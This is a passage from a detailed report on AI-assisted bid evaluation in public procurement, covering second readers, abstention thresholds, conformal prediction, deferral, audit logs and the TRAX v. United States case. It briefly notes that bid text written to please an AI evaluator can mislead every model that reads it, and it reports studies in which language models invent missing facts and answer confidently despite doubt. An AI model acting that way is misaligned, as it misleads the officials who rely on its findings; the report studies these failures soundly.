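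Reviewers can still use disagreement between models to decide where to look. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but when at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63.1%. Leaving undisputed findings unread would be risky, though, since about one in eleven unanimous answers was wrong. The error rate is probably lower for compliance findings, because Kohli's test included many items on which people also disagreed.

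Text written to please an AI evaluator, a risk that K&L Gates raises on Mondaq, can mislead every model that reads it.

### Second readers in breast screening

People seem to share fewer errors with one another than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That comparison is biased in people's favor because the answer key was the majority view of human annotators, so a mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer.

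Breast screening provides real-world evidence on second readers. In many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, and a consensus meeting or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Most mammograms show no cancer, so reading them is repetitive, and radiologists are in short supply.

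MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

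In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
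|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity and specificity. Gommers and colleagues define an interval cancer as one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer rates amount to roughly 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*,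 this 12% difference was not statistically significant. The trial did establish, however, that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

The MASAI trial supports using second readers selectively. A city could save most of its second readings for the findings that matter most or look most doubtful. But the trial doesn't show how much a second reader adds, because no group relied on a single radiologist working without AI. It also tested the risk scores and the marks together, so the marks may have produced much of the gain. The radiologists weren't checking the software independently, since they could see its marks.

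Procurement review also differs from cancer screening. Radiologists examine the image itself, whereas a procurement reviewer may see only the tool's sentence about a document. Cancers that screening misses usually come to light eventually, so the researchers could count them. In procurement, a wrongly excluded boiler company may complain, but nobody may ever notice that the winner's certificate had expired. Bidders might also rewrite their documents to get a better score, a problem that screening doesn't have.

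Other screening studies come closer to an independent second check. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the remaining radiologist and the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated the same arrangement on 275,900 cases. The arrangement could have cut the radiologists' workload by 30% to 45%, but the share of cases needing arbitration would have risen from 3.3% to 12.3%. At those rates, the boiler tender would produce 123 disputed findings instead of 33. A city that buys a second check without staff to settle the disputes may end up accepting whichever answer is more convenient.

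### Whether a second check makes the first less careful

A reviewer who knows that someone else will also check the work may take less care. Deloitte's report for the Australian government, which contained invented references, could be an example, since both the firm and the department had the chance to check them.

In the boiler example, a second check of every finding would still be worthwhile if only the first reviewer became careless. Even if that reviewer stopped checking altogether, a second check that misses 30% of the errors would leave 12, compared with 20 for one careful reviewer working alone. The arrangement fails if both checkers rely on each other. If the first then misses 70% of the errors and the second 60%, with ρ = 0.4, 20.4 errors survive, so the city pays for two checks but catches slightly fewer errors than one careful reviewer would.

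Selective second checks have a different weakness, which is that the reviewer may also relax on findings that don't get one. Suppose that 10 of the 40 errors are in the important findings, which get a second check, and that the reviewer now misses 60% of all errors instead of 50%. With the same second check as before and ρ = 0.4, the errors left in the important findings fall from 5 to 2.7. But the reviewer misses 18 of the other 30 errors instead of 15, so the total left rises from 20 to 20.7. The city might accept that trade if the important findings decide who wins, but it should know that the total may rise.

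The screening trials don't settle how much less carefully people check when someone else will check too. Most examinations in MASAI's AI group had only one reader, and sensitivity was higher than with two readers. Readers may have concentrated harder because nobody else would look, but the software's marks could explain the result just as well. This concern applies least to recalculation by code, which runs the same way every time and relieves the reviewer of the calculation.

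A city could measure how knowing about the second check affects its own reviewers. It could tell them about the check in some tenders, chosen at random, and not in others, then compare their detection rates on findings with known answers.

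## Abstention under uncertainty

A tool that abstains when it is uncertain leaves fewer mistakes for a second check to catch, because it refers doubtful questions to a person, as Lobel's division of the work requires. But if it abstains too often, the reviewer has to go back to reading whole bids, so someone must decide how uncertain the tool should be before it abstains.

### Chow's rule

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) trace the problem of when to abstain to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may refuse to classify. Chow's rule compares the loss from a possible error with the loss from avoiding it.

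Let *p* be the probability that the tool's finding is right, *C* the cost of a wrong finding and *M* the cost of a manual check. If the tool answers, the expected cost of error is (1 − p)C. If it abstains, the city pays *M*, assuming that the person who checks gets it right. The tool should therefore answer only when

(1 − p)C < M, which is the same as p > 1 − M/C

Suppose a wrong finding in the boiler tender costs 20 times as much as a correct manual check, so C = 20 and M = 1. The tool should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. Answering costs 0.6 on average at 97% and 2 at 90%, compared with 1 for a check.

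The confidence threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If wrongly reporting a missing certificate could exclude a company, and would be 200 times as harmful as abstaining, the tool should answer only when it is more than 99.5% confident. For a minor preference, where a mistake would be four times as harmful as abstaining, 75% is enough. The city should set these thresholds, rather than the supplier shipping one for every finding, because the city knows better how harmful a wrongful exclusion would be.

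### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Two figures describe how a tool abstains: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose a tool abstains on 150 of 1,000 findings and gets about 13 of the other 850 wrong. Its coverage is 85% and its selective risk is about 1.5%.

Without abstention, the tool made 40 errors, so the other 27 were among the 150 findings it left open. That is an error rate of 18%, which means the tool selected doubtful cases well. Abstaining on 150 findings at random would have avoided only 6 errors.

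With the costs above, accepting every finding unread costs 40 × 20 = 800. Checking all 1,000 by hand costs 1,000 if the checks are perfect. Abstaining on 150 findings costs 150 for the checks and 255 for the remaining errors, or 405 in total.

A buyer needs both figures, because a tool can achieve almost any selective risk by answering only the easiest questions. The 95% threshold applies to the least certain finding that the tool still answers. Most of the other answers will be less likely to be wrong, so the threshold doesn't imply that 5% of all answers are wrong.

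Chow's rule works only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and likewise at other levels. With a loss of 20 for each wrong answer and 1 for each check, if only 85 of 100 findings reported at 95% confidence are right, answering them all gives a loss of 15 × 20 = 300, while checking them all would give a loss of 100.

Calibration alone doesn't ensure that a tool abstains when it should. A tool that reported 96% confidence for every finding in the boiler tender would be perfectly calibrated, since 4% of its findings are wrong, but it would never abstain.

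### Four ways to decide when to abstain

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The supplier runs the tool on old tenders with known answers, looks at how accuracy changes with confidence, and picks a cut-off. It isn't obvious which number to use as a language model's confidence. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, but that measures how likely the wording is, rather than the claim. For example, the probability may be split between "the certificate is valid" and "the insurance is in force", although they mean the same thing. The supplier could instead ask the model to state its confidence, but research reviewed in *I’m Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that language models were often overconfident and that the doubts they expressed were poorly calibrated.

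A second method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs return "met" and one returns "not met", the tool answers or abstains depending on the cut-off. This needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, but it multiplies the computation required. It also relies on mistakes varying between runs, but ten runs can all misread the same poor scan, as two models can.

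#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, together with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For a guarantee of 95%, the common "split" version works like this:

1. The city collects 199 findings from old tenders and establishes the right answer to each.
2. For each finding, it records a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the right answer.
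3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 190th, because 95% of 200 (the 199 old findings plus the new one) is 190. Suppose this score is 0.60.
4. For a new finding, the tool keeps every answer whose score is at most 0.60, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 40%.

If the tool gives "met" a probability of 97%, only "met" remains and the tool answers. If it gives "met" 55% and "not met" 45%, both remain and the tool abstains.

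The set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is. The guarantee requires only that the old and new findings are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have arrived in any order. (Researchers call this guarantee "coverage" too, but it is a different quantity from the share of cases answered.)

This guarantee is an average, so it could hold with 97.5% coverage on the nine tenths of findings that rest on clean documents and only 72.5% on the rest. It also doesn't cap selective risk at 5%. A set containing both "met" and "not met" can't be wrong, so all errors occur in findings the tool answered. If the tool answers 850 of 1,000 findings, the guarantee allows 50 errors among them, or 5.9%. A city that wanted a selective risk of 1.5% would need a much stricter guarantee, which would make the tool abstain more.

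Sets are more informative when several answers are possible. For a staffing plan rated on a five-point scale, "good or acceptable" gives an evaluator more information than a blank. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial and found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee. A conformal set grows when the model is less certain, so its size indicates how uncertain the model is. That comparison doesn't show whether a set would work better for a city than a plain deferral. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also notes that the best way to use such a set is "underdefined". An evaluator who sees "good or acceptable" still has to choose, and the set doesn't show which rating is more likely.

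#### Learning to defer

Chow's rule as derived above assumes that the person always gets the answer right. Learning to defer drops this assumption and estimates the person's errors as well as the tool's. If the person would be wrong with probability *h*, passing on the finding costs M + Ch, and the tool should answer when

p > 1 − M/C − h

Suppose the tool has 93% confidence in each of two findings. One concerns a date on a single page, which staff misread 1% of the time, so the threshold for answering is 94% and the tool should refer the finding to staff. The other concerns a clause somewhere in a 400-page annex, which staff miss 10% of the time, so the threshold is 85% and the tool should answer because a person would probably do worse.

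The best-known test of this idea in medicine is CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. It uses the confidence score of an existing diagnostic AI to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or send the image to clinicians. The researchers trained it on past cases, using the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each level of the score, and defers to the clinicians at the levels where they are right more often. It doesn't need access to the diagnostic AI's internals, so a city could in principle add a similar system to a commercial tool if the supplier reveals the confidence scores.

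On mammograms from 25,856 British women, the simulated combination found as many cancers as the usual two readers with arbitration. It reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case and recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48. Some examinations therefore had no human reader, whereas in the MASAI trial at least one radiologist read every examination.

The results for tuberculosis were more mixed. The researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh, and it improved on three of them. The other two were already much better than the radiologists. To see whether any rule based on confidence could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on its test cases, and even then it gained almost nothing. Deferring to a person helps only if the person does better on the cases where the tool is weak, and a city can't assume that its evaluators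 will.

### When new tenders differ from old ones

All four methods learn from the past. Suppose the city replaces its boilers with heat pumps and runs its first tender for maintaining them.

| Method | What it takes from old tenders | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | How accuracy varies with confidence | The tool reports high confidence about unfamiliar certificates and is wrong more often |
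| Repeated answers | How much agreement makes an answer reliable | Every run applies the same outdated boiler rule |
| Conformal prediction | The distribution of past scores | Old and new findings are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee lapses |
| Learning to defer | The error rates of the tool and the staff | Staff who know boilers make more mistakes about heat pumps than the records suggest |

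CoDoC offers some evidence that retraining the rule for deferring can help when a system becomes less accurate in a new setting. The diagnostic AI in its British breast cancer system lost accuracy when moved to an American screening centre, so the researchers retrained only the deferral rule on local cases. The combination then had 6.9 percentage points higher sensitivity than the centre's single readers and needed 55% fewer human readings. But the retraining used 8,783 local cases, and a city buying heat pump maintenance for the first time has none. It would be safer for staff to check every finding in that first tender and use the results to set the threshold for the second.

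### Whether language models abstain

The methods above use a rule outside the model to determine when the system should abstain. Many tools instead rely on the language model itself to recognise when it can't answer, and the evidence on how well this works is discouraging.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, someone gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine the dog needs, but doesn't mention its weight. A good response would ask for the weight or explain that the answer depends on it.

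The main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so the problem was too little caution. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.

Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and letting them reason longer generally reduced abstention further. When a question lacked a needed fact, they often invented it and gave a firm answer, even when doubt had appeared in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

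In procurement, the most relevant reason to abstain is probably a missing fact. If a tender requires an engineer within two hours and a bid offers only "prompt" night service, the model should report that the bid doesn't give a response time. A model that assumes two hours would wrongly mark the requirement as met.

How developers train and score models may partly explain why models guess instead of abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none, and that this also applies to models that reason or search for documents. Ordinary test scoring also rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with only a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by answering.

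A test that subtracts points for mistakes could reward the behaviour Chow's rule recommends. With 1 point for a right answer, −19 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering raises the expected score only when p − 19(1 − p) > 0, which again means p > 95%. A city comparing suppliers could score their tools this way, and would probably rank them differently than it would by accuracy alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention, though they doubt that it enables models to reason about uncertainty. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o1, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current tools. Their method of making questions unanswerable is still useful. They deleted necessary background from ordinary maths and science problems. A city could similarly remove the insurance certificate or the night rota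 from copies of old bids and count how often the tool still reports "met".

### What people do when a tool defers

CoDoC's results come from simulations that use opinions clinicians had already given. The simulations assume that clinicians would judge a case the same way if it were deferred to them, but experiments with people suggest that this assumption is wrong.

Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people to decide whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images on which an AI model had deferred, and the model's guess was right for half. The researchers varied whether participants learned that the model had deferred and whether they saw its guess. People were right 58.4% of the time when they were shown neither and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder. Showing the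 guess reduced accuracy overall.

Whether a tool should hide its guess when it abstains depends on how often the guess is wrong. In the experiment, seeing only the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, compared with seeing no message. Hiding the guess is therefore better only if it is wrong more than about 37% of the time. It was wrong half the time in the experiment, but in the boiler example it would be wrong for 18% of the deferred findings, so showing it might help. The participants were volunteers looking at photographs, so the city would have to measure the effect with its own staff.

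Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied a situation closer to bid evaluation, in which a tool answers some questions about a case and abstains on others. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw an AI's predictions. One group saw all the predictions, and the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

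The results below cover the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers also withheld to make the system imperfect.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

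Abstention removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition, but many may still have taken it that way. The conditions the AI did name may also have come to mind more easily. Since everyone did the unaided cases first, tiredness could explain some of the difference.

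The extra missed treatments appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used such tools. Their false negative rate rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points for experienced users, but the researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance. Practice may help, although the experienced group also included more physicians and older people.

In a tender, the equivalent mistake is to overlook a defect. If the tool flags three missing documents in a bid and abstains on the insurance certificate, the evaluator may deal with the three and assume the insurance is fine. The software could prevent this by keeping the insurance item open until the evaluator enters "met" or "not met" and the supporting page.

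### Whether abstention floods reviewers

Abstention hands work back to people who bought the tool to save time, and how serious this is depends on the task. Bondi and colleagues tested a model that sorted wildlife photographs with 97.2% accuracy and deferred on only 1% of them. They estimated that staff would spend at most 3 hours a month reviewing about 1,000 images, instead of 302 hours reviewing all of them. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so many of the deferred images did need human review.

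A bid evaluation tool would probably abstain more often. An official with four hours for the boiler tender would have 96 seconds for each of the 150 deferred findings. That is much better than 14 seconds for each of 1,000, but still less than the three minutes assumed earlier for searching a document.

Deferred findings are also likely to be harder than average for people. In the Serengeti experiment, participants who didn't see the model's guess were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. If the city's staff make mistakes on 5% of the 150 deferred findings, the tender will contain about 20 errors, including the 13 in the answered findings. That is fewer than the 29.6 left when the reviewer checks all 1,000. But if staff get more than about 11% of the deferred findings wrong, having the reviewer check everything would leave fewer errors.

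If the tool would defer 150 findings but city staff have time to check only 80, the supplier can cap the deferral rate, as Bondi and colleagues did. The tool then answers some questions that Chow's rule would send to a person. The city should use its 80 checks on the findings where the expected harm from an error is highest and label the other 70 as unchecked. Presenting those 70 as ordinary answers would hide the staff shortage from whoever signs the evaluation.

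### Whether reviewers take silence as certainty

The time saving also depends on the reviewer not checking the 850 findings the tool answered. At the detection and false override rates used earlier (50% and 1%), checking them would correct 6.4 errors and introduce 8.4, leaving the city with more errors than before. But if the reviewer skips them, nobody looks for the 13 errors they contain. A critic could object that abstaining on some findings makes the tool's other answers seem more reliable than they are.

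In a partial test, Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult medical questions. Some answered without AI, while the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The hedges were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

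First-person hedges raised participants' overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. If people took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, those who saw hedges on some answers should have accepted more of the unhedged wrong answers than those who never saw hedges.

| Search engine | Wrong answers corrected, no hedge | Wrong answers corrected, with hedge |
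|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 33.0% | – |
| Hedges half its answers in the first person | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Hedges half its answers impersonally | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Participants didn't become more gullible about unhedged answers. With first-person hedges, they seem to have become more careful about them, although this analysis was exploratory. People still accepted most of the wrong unhedged answers, and one participant reported assuming that the system was usually right when it seemed confident.

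The result may not apply to a good procurement tool used every day. In the experiment, unhedged answers were wrong half the time, and participants saw only eight questions. A reviewer who learns that unflagged findings are right 98.5% of the time will have good reason to trust them and, because human attention is limited, will probably stop checking them.

Hedges have practical drawbacks too. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. Small changes in wording can also greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they did so 4% of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". A supplier that let the language model choose its own phrases could therefore change how often reviewers accept its findings without changing how accurate those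 findings are. A fixed label such as "not determined: check pages 210 to 215" would avoid this and show the reviewer where to start.

For the answered findings, the city could display the measured selective risk, for example "about 13 of these 850 findings are probably wrong", and have someone check a random sample in each tender. A sample of 85 would contain only one or two errors on average, so the city would have to combine samples from several tenders to tell whether the risk was still 1.5%.

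## Logs that let an auditor reconstruct a recommendation

To combine samples from several tenders, a city needs to know which version of the tool produced each finding and what the reviewer did with it. An auditor who asks two years later why a boiler company lost needs the same information. Both depend on the event log, which they can use to find out whether the tool misread a page or never received it, and whether anybody checked. The log doesn't correct a wrong finding during the evaluation.

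### What the log has to contain

To follow a finding from the bid to the award, an auditor needs nine kinds of information. (The hash in the first row is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents and that changes if the file does.)

| The log holds | Without it |
|---|---|
| Version and hash of every document | Nobody can prove that the file on the server is the one the tool read |
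| Prompt and settings | Nobody can tell whether the tool treated all five bids alike |
| Model version | A fault that began with an update looks like bad luck |
| Retrieved passages | A page that the search missed looks the same as a page that the model misread |
| Every output shown, including discarded drafts | An official could rerun a finding until it suited them and keep only the last version |
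| Who saw each output, and when | An agency can claim that nobody used it |
| Edits | The tool's words and the reviewer's words run together |
| Overrides, with reasons | Correcting a mistake looks the same as doing a bidder a favour |
| Final text | The auditor can't connect the log to the award decision |

Prompts are easy to forget to log because they seem like part of the conversation rather than the evaluation. If an evaluator asks the tool to "list the weaknesses in this staffing plan" for one bid and to "summarise this staffing plan" for another, the first bid will probably end up with more recorded weaknesses, whatever the plans contain. An article in the National Law Review warns that evaluators who rely heavily on AI may struggle to explain which prompts they used, whether anyone verified the output, and whether they treated all bidders consistently.

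The log can also include the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, although that text may not show how the model reached its answer.

### A missing certificate in the log

Suppose the tool reports that one boiler company has no insurance certificate, but the certificate is on page 212 of an annex. The log for that finding might look like this invented example.

| Time | Event | Details |
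|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:02 | Software converts the annex to text | Annex 3, version 1, hash 7c1e…; page 212 unreadable |
| 09:14 | Search returns five passages | Question about liability insurance; pages 14, 15, 88, 131 and 190 |
| 09:14 | Model writes the finding | Model version, prompt 12, settings; "Requirement 47: certificate missing" |
| 10:41:20 | Reviewer A opens the finding | No bid document opened |
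| 10:41:33 | Reviewer A accepts it | No comment |
| 4 March, 15:20 | Reviewer B opens annex 3 | Page 212 on screen for 40 seconds |
| 15:22 | Reviewer B overrides the finding | "Met: certificate on page 212, valid until March 2028" |
| 5 March, 16:10 | Committee approves the final text | "Requirement 47: met" |

The certificate was not among the five passages given to the model, so a better model would have made the same mistake. If page 212 had been among them, the model would have been at fault. The city needs a better scan, or a rule that sends unreadable pages to a person. The auditor can also search the log for other "missing" findings in bids with unreadable pages.

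The four-hour deadline allows only about 14 seconds per finding. Reviewer A spent 13 seconds on the finding and opened nothing, which would look careless to an auditor who didn't know about the deadline. The log should therefore include how many findings the city assigned to each reviewer and when they were due, so that reviewer A doesn't become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

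Once someone has established the right answers for a sample of findings, the city can use the log to calculate each stage's detection rate and false override rate. Here reviewer A missed an error that reviewer B caught. A file with only the final text would not show that the tool had been wrong.

### Why rerunning the model is no substitute

Feeding the same bid to the same model again may not produce the same finding, so a supplier can't rely on reruns as a substitute for storing outputs.

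The supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model. The search may also return different passages because the supplier has changed how it splits or ranks the text. Even with the same model and passages, the output may differ because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model should always take the most likely candidate.

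The output can vary even at a temperature setting of zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. The difference is tiny, but if "met" and "missing" are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

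Rerunning a finding is still useful for testing the tool. If the tool reports the certificate as missing in all 20 of 20 runs, the cause is probably systematic, such as the bad scan. If it does so in only 3, the original finding was partly due to chance. The log has to store the original output because rerunning the tool can't show what was on the reviewer's screen on 3 March.

### Detecting changes to the log

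A losing bidder may suspect that the city altered its log after the complaint arrived. Hash chaining lets an outsider check whether it did. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same code, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

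In a chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits the entry for 10:41:33 to claim that reviewer A opened page 212, its hash changes and no longer matches the one included in the next entry. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate every later hash.

An administrator with full control of the log could do that in seconds, or delete the last few entries. The city should therefore send the latest hash to an outside body, such as the national audit office, at the end of each day. The hash's 64 characters reveal nothing practical about the bids, but they allow the office to detect later changes to any entry up to that point. If someone later rewrote the entries for 3 March, the chain would no longer match the hash the office received that evening.

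Chaining shows only that nobody has altered the entries since the city sent the hash. It can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal work that was never logged, such as a summary that an evaluator got from a chatbot on a personal phone.

### Export, retention and confidentiality

Auditors should be able to read the log without the supplier's software, since the city may have changed suppliers before the audit. The log should therefore be exportable in a plain format that many programs can open, such as CSV or JSON. The export needs a description of each field, the time zone and the hashes, so that the auditor can verify the chain independently. A PDF of screenshots would be impractical for counting overrides across twenty tenders. Commercial licences may restrict access to the log, so the contract should give the buyer the right to export it, including after the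 contract ends.

A common technical standard might make this easier. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, have been developing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. In 2025 it reached the draft international standard stage, in which national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. A buyer that wants to cite it should check whether a final edition has come out and name that edition in the contract. Complying with a general AI standard probably wouldn't guarantee that the logs record the details procurement needs, such as the requirement number and the page of the bid.

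The log should last as long as the rest of the procurement file, and longer if a dispute is still running. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would be too short for many bid protests. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since five 100-token passages for each of 1,000 findings take up about 2.5 megabytes.

Confidentiality is harder, because a complete log contains the most sensitive parts of every bid. Someone with access to the log but not to the bids could read five companies' prices and working methods before the award. The city can reduce this risk by logging a passage's location, such as "annex 3, page 212, characters 400 to 900", instead of its text, and keeping the document under stricter access. The city can then also delete a bid without breaking the chain when the retention period ends, because the chain contains only the document's hash.

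Hashes can reveal short pieces of information, however. If a monthly fee is a whole number of euros between 1,000 and 9,999, there are only 9,000 possibilities, and a rival could hash them all and look for the match. Hashing the fee together with a long, secret random number prevents this.

A losing bidder's access also needs limits. American bid protests already use protective orders, which restrict who may see confidential material. GAO, for example, issued its decision in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) under such an order before releasing it publicly.

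### The Army's FAST TRACK test

That decision came early in a dispute that shows why these records matter. TRAX, a Las Vegas company, had lost a contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) describes the site as the Defense Department's largest open-air land test range. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* reports that, according to the complaint, the winner, Southwest Range Services, was $29.4 million more expensive.

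TRAX first protested to GAO, alleging that the winner had a conflict of interest and that the Army had evaluated the proposals unreasonably. GAO denied the protest on 14 May 2026. Federal News Network reports that GAO acknowledged the Army had wrongly assigned TRAX a weakness but called this a "harmless error" that hadn't hurt the company's chances.

TRAX then took the case to the US Court of Federal Claims. It argued that the weakness looked like "a classic AI hallucination, with made-up references to TRAX's proposal", and that nobody on the evaluation board had checked it. According to TRAX, the Army said the source selection authority hadn't used AI to evaluate proposals but refused to say whether the board had relied on it. TRAX also claimed the source selection authority had simply adopted the board's findings.

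According to the National Law Review's account of the case, the Army had asked an analyst to test an AI platform called FAST TRACK for use in future source selections, and the analyst used it to evaluate three real proposals from this competition. The government at first told the court that the board had seen only one of the three resulting reports and had found it "not useable". It argued that the reports didn't belong in the administrative record, the collection of documents on which the court reviews an award, because they had never entered the contract file or affected the decision.

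Later written statements to the court contradicted part of this account. The reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two board members, who were all involved in the procurement.

In *TRAX International Corp. v. United States*, No. 26-796, publicly reissued on 22 September 2026, the court held that all three reports belonged in the record. It distinguished considering a report from relying on it. The whole board had met to look at one report, so it had considered that report whether or not members found it useful. For the other two, sending them to the contracting officer and two board members was enough. The court also found the reports relevant because they assessed the competing proposals and weren't generic demonstrations of the software.

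The government also claimed that the analyst had generated the reports after the board finished its evaluations, which the other party disputed. The court thought the government's account unlikely because one report overlapped with the board's final evaluation of the same company. With a time-stamped log, the court would not have had to infer the order of events from similar wording.

Because the reports were in the record, the court could compare them with the board's work. Several passages in the evaluation of the third company, neither TRAX nor the winner, were nearly identical to the AI report, sentence for sentence. These matches were much stronger evidence than the government's assurance that nobody had used the tool.

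TRAX still lost. The evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range had minimal overlap, and TRAX couldn't trace to AI any actual error in the findings it challenged. The court also refused to let the board's possible use of AI reduce its deference to those findings. Another article in the National Law Review quotes the court as holding that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance. That article calls the court appellate, but it is a trial court whose decisions are appealed to the Federal Circuit. Its ruling therefore doesn't bind other judges of the same court. The ruling also doesn't require agencies to preserve every AI-generated analysis.

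The court has since questioned the government's statements. On 5 October it issued a separate order seeking more information about the declarations. On 8 October, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* that a judge of the court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they shouldn't face sanctions for factual misrepresentations about the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. The judge's order imposes no penalty yet.

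The Federal Circuit (2024) upheld sanctions against the government for repeatedly leaving material evidence out of the record in a protest by Oak Grove Technologies, even though it overturned the judgment that had favoured the company. According to PubKGroup's summary of a ruling on omitted documents, a court can impose sanctions without finding bad faith, and agencies can't decide subjectively which records are relevant. An agency that doesn't know which AI reports its staff generated, or who received them, risks unintentionally making a false statement to a court.

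A good log inside FAST TRACK would have shown that the analyst generated three reports, but it might not have shown that somebody then passed them on as ordinary files. The agency could tell staff to share a link to the report instead, so that the software records each person who opens it.

### Reports that nobody keeps

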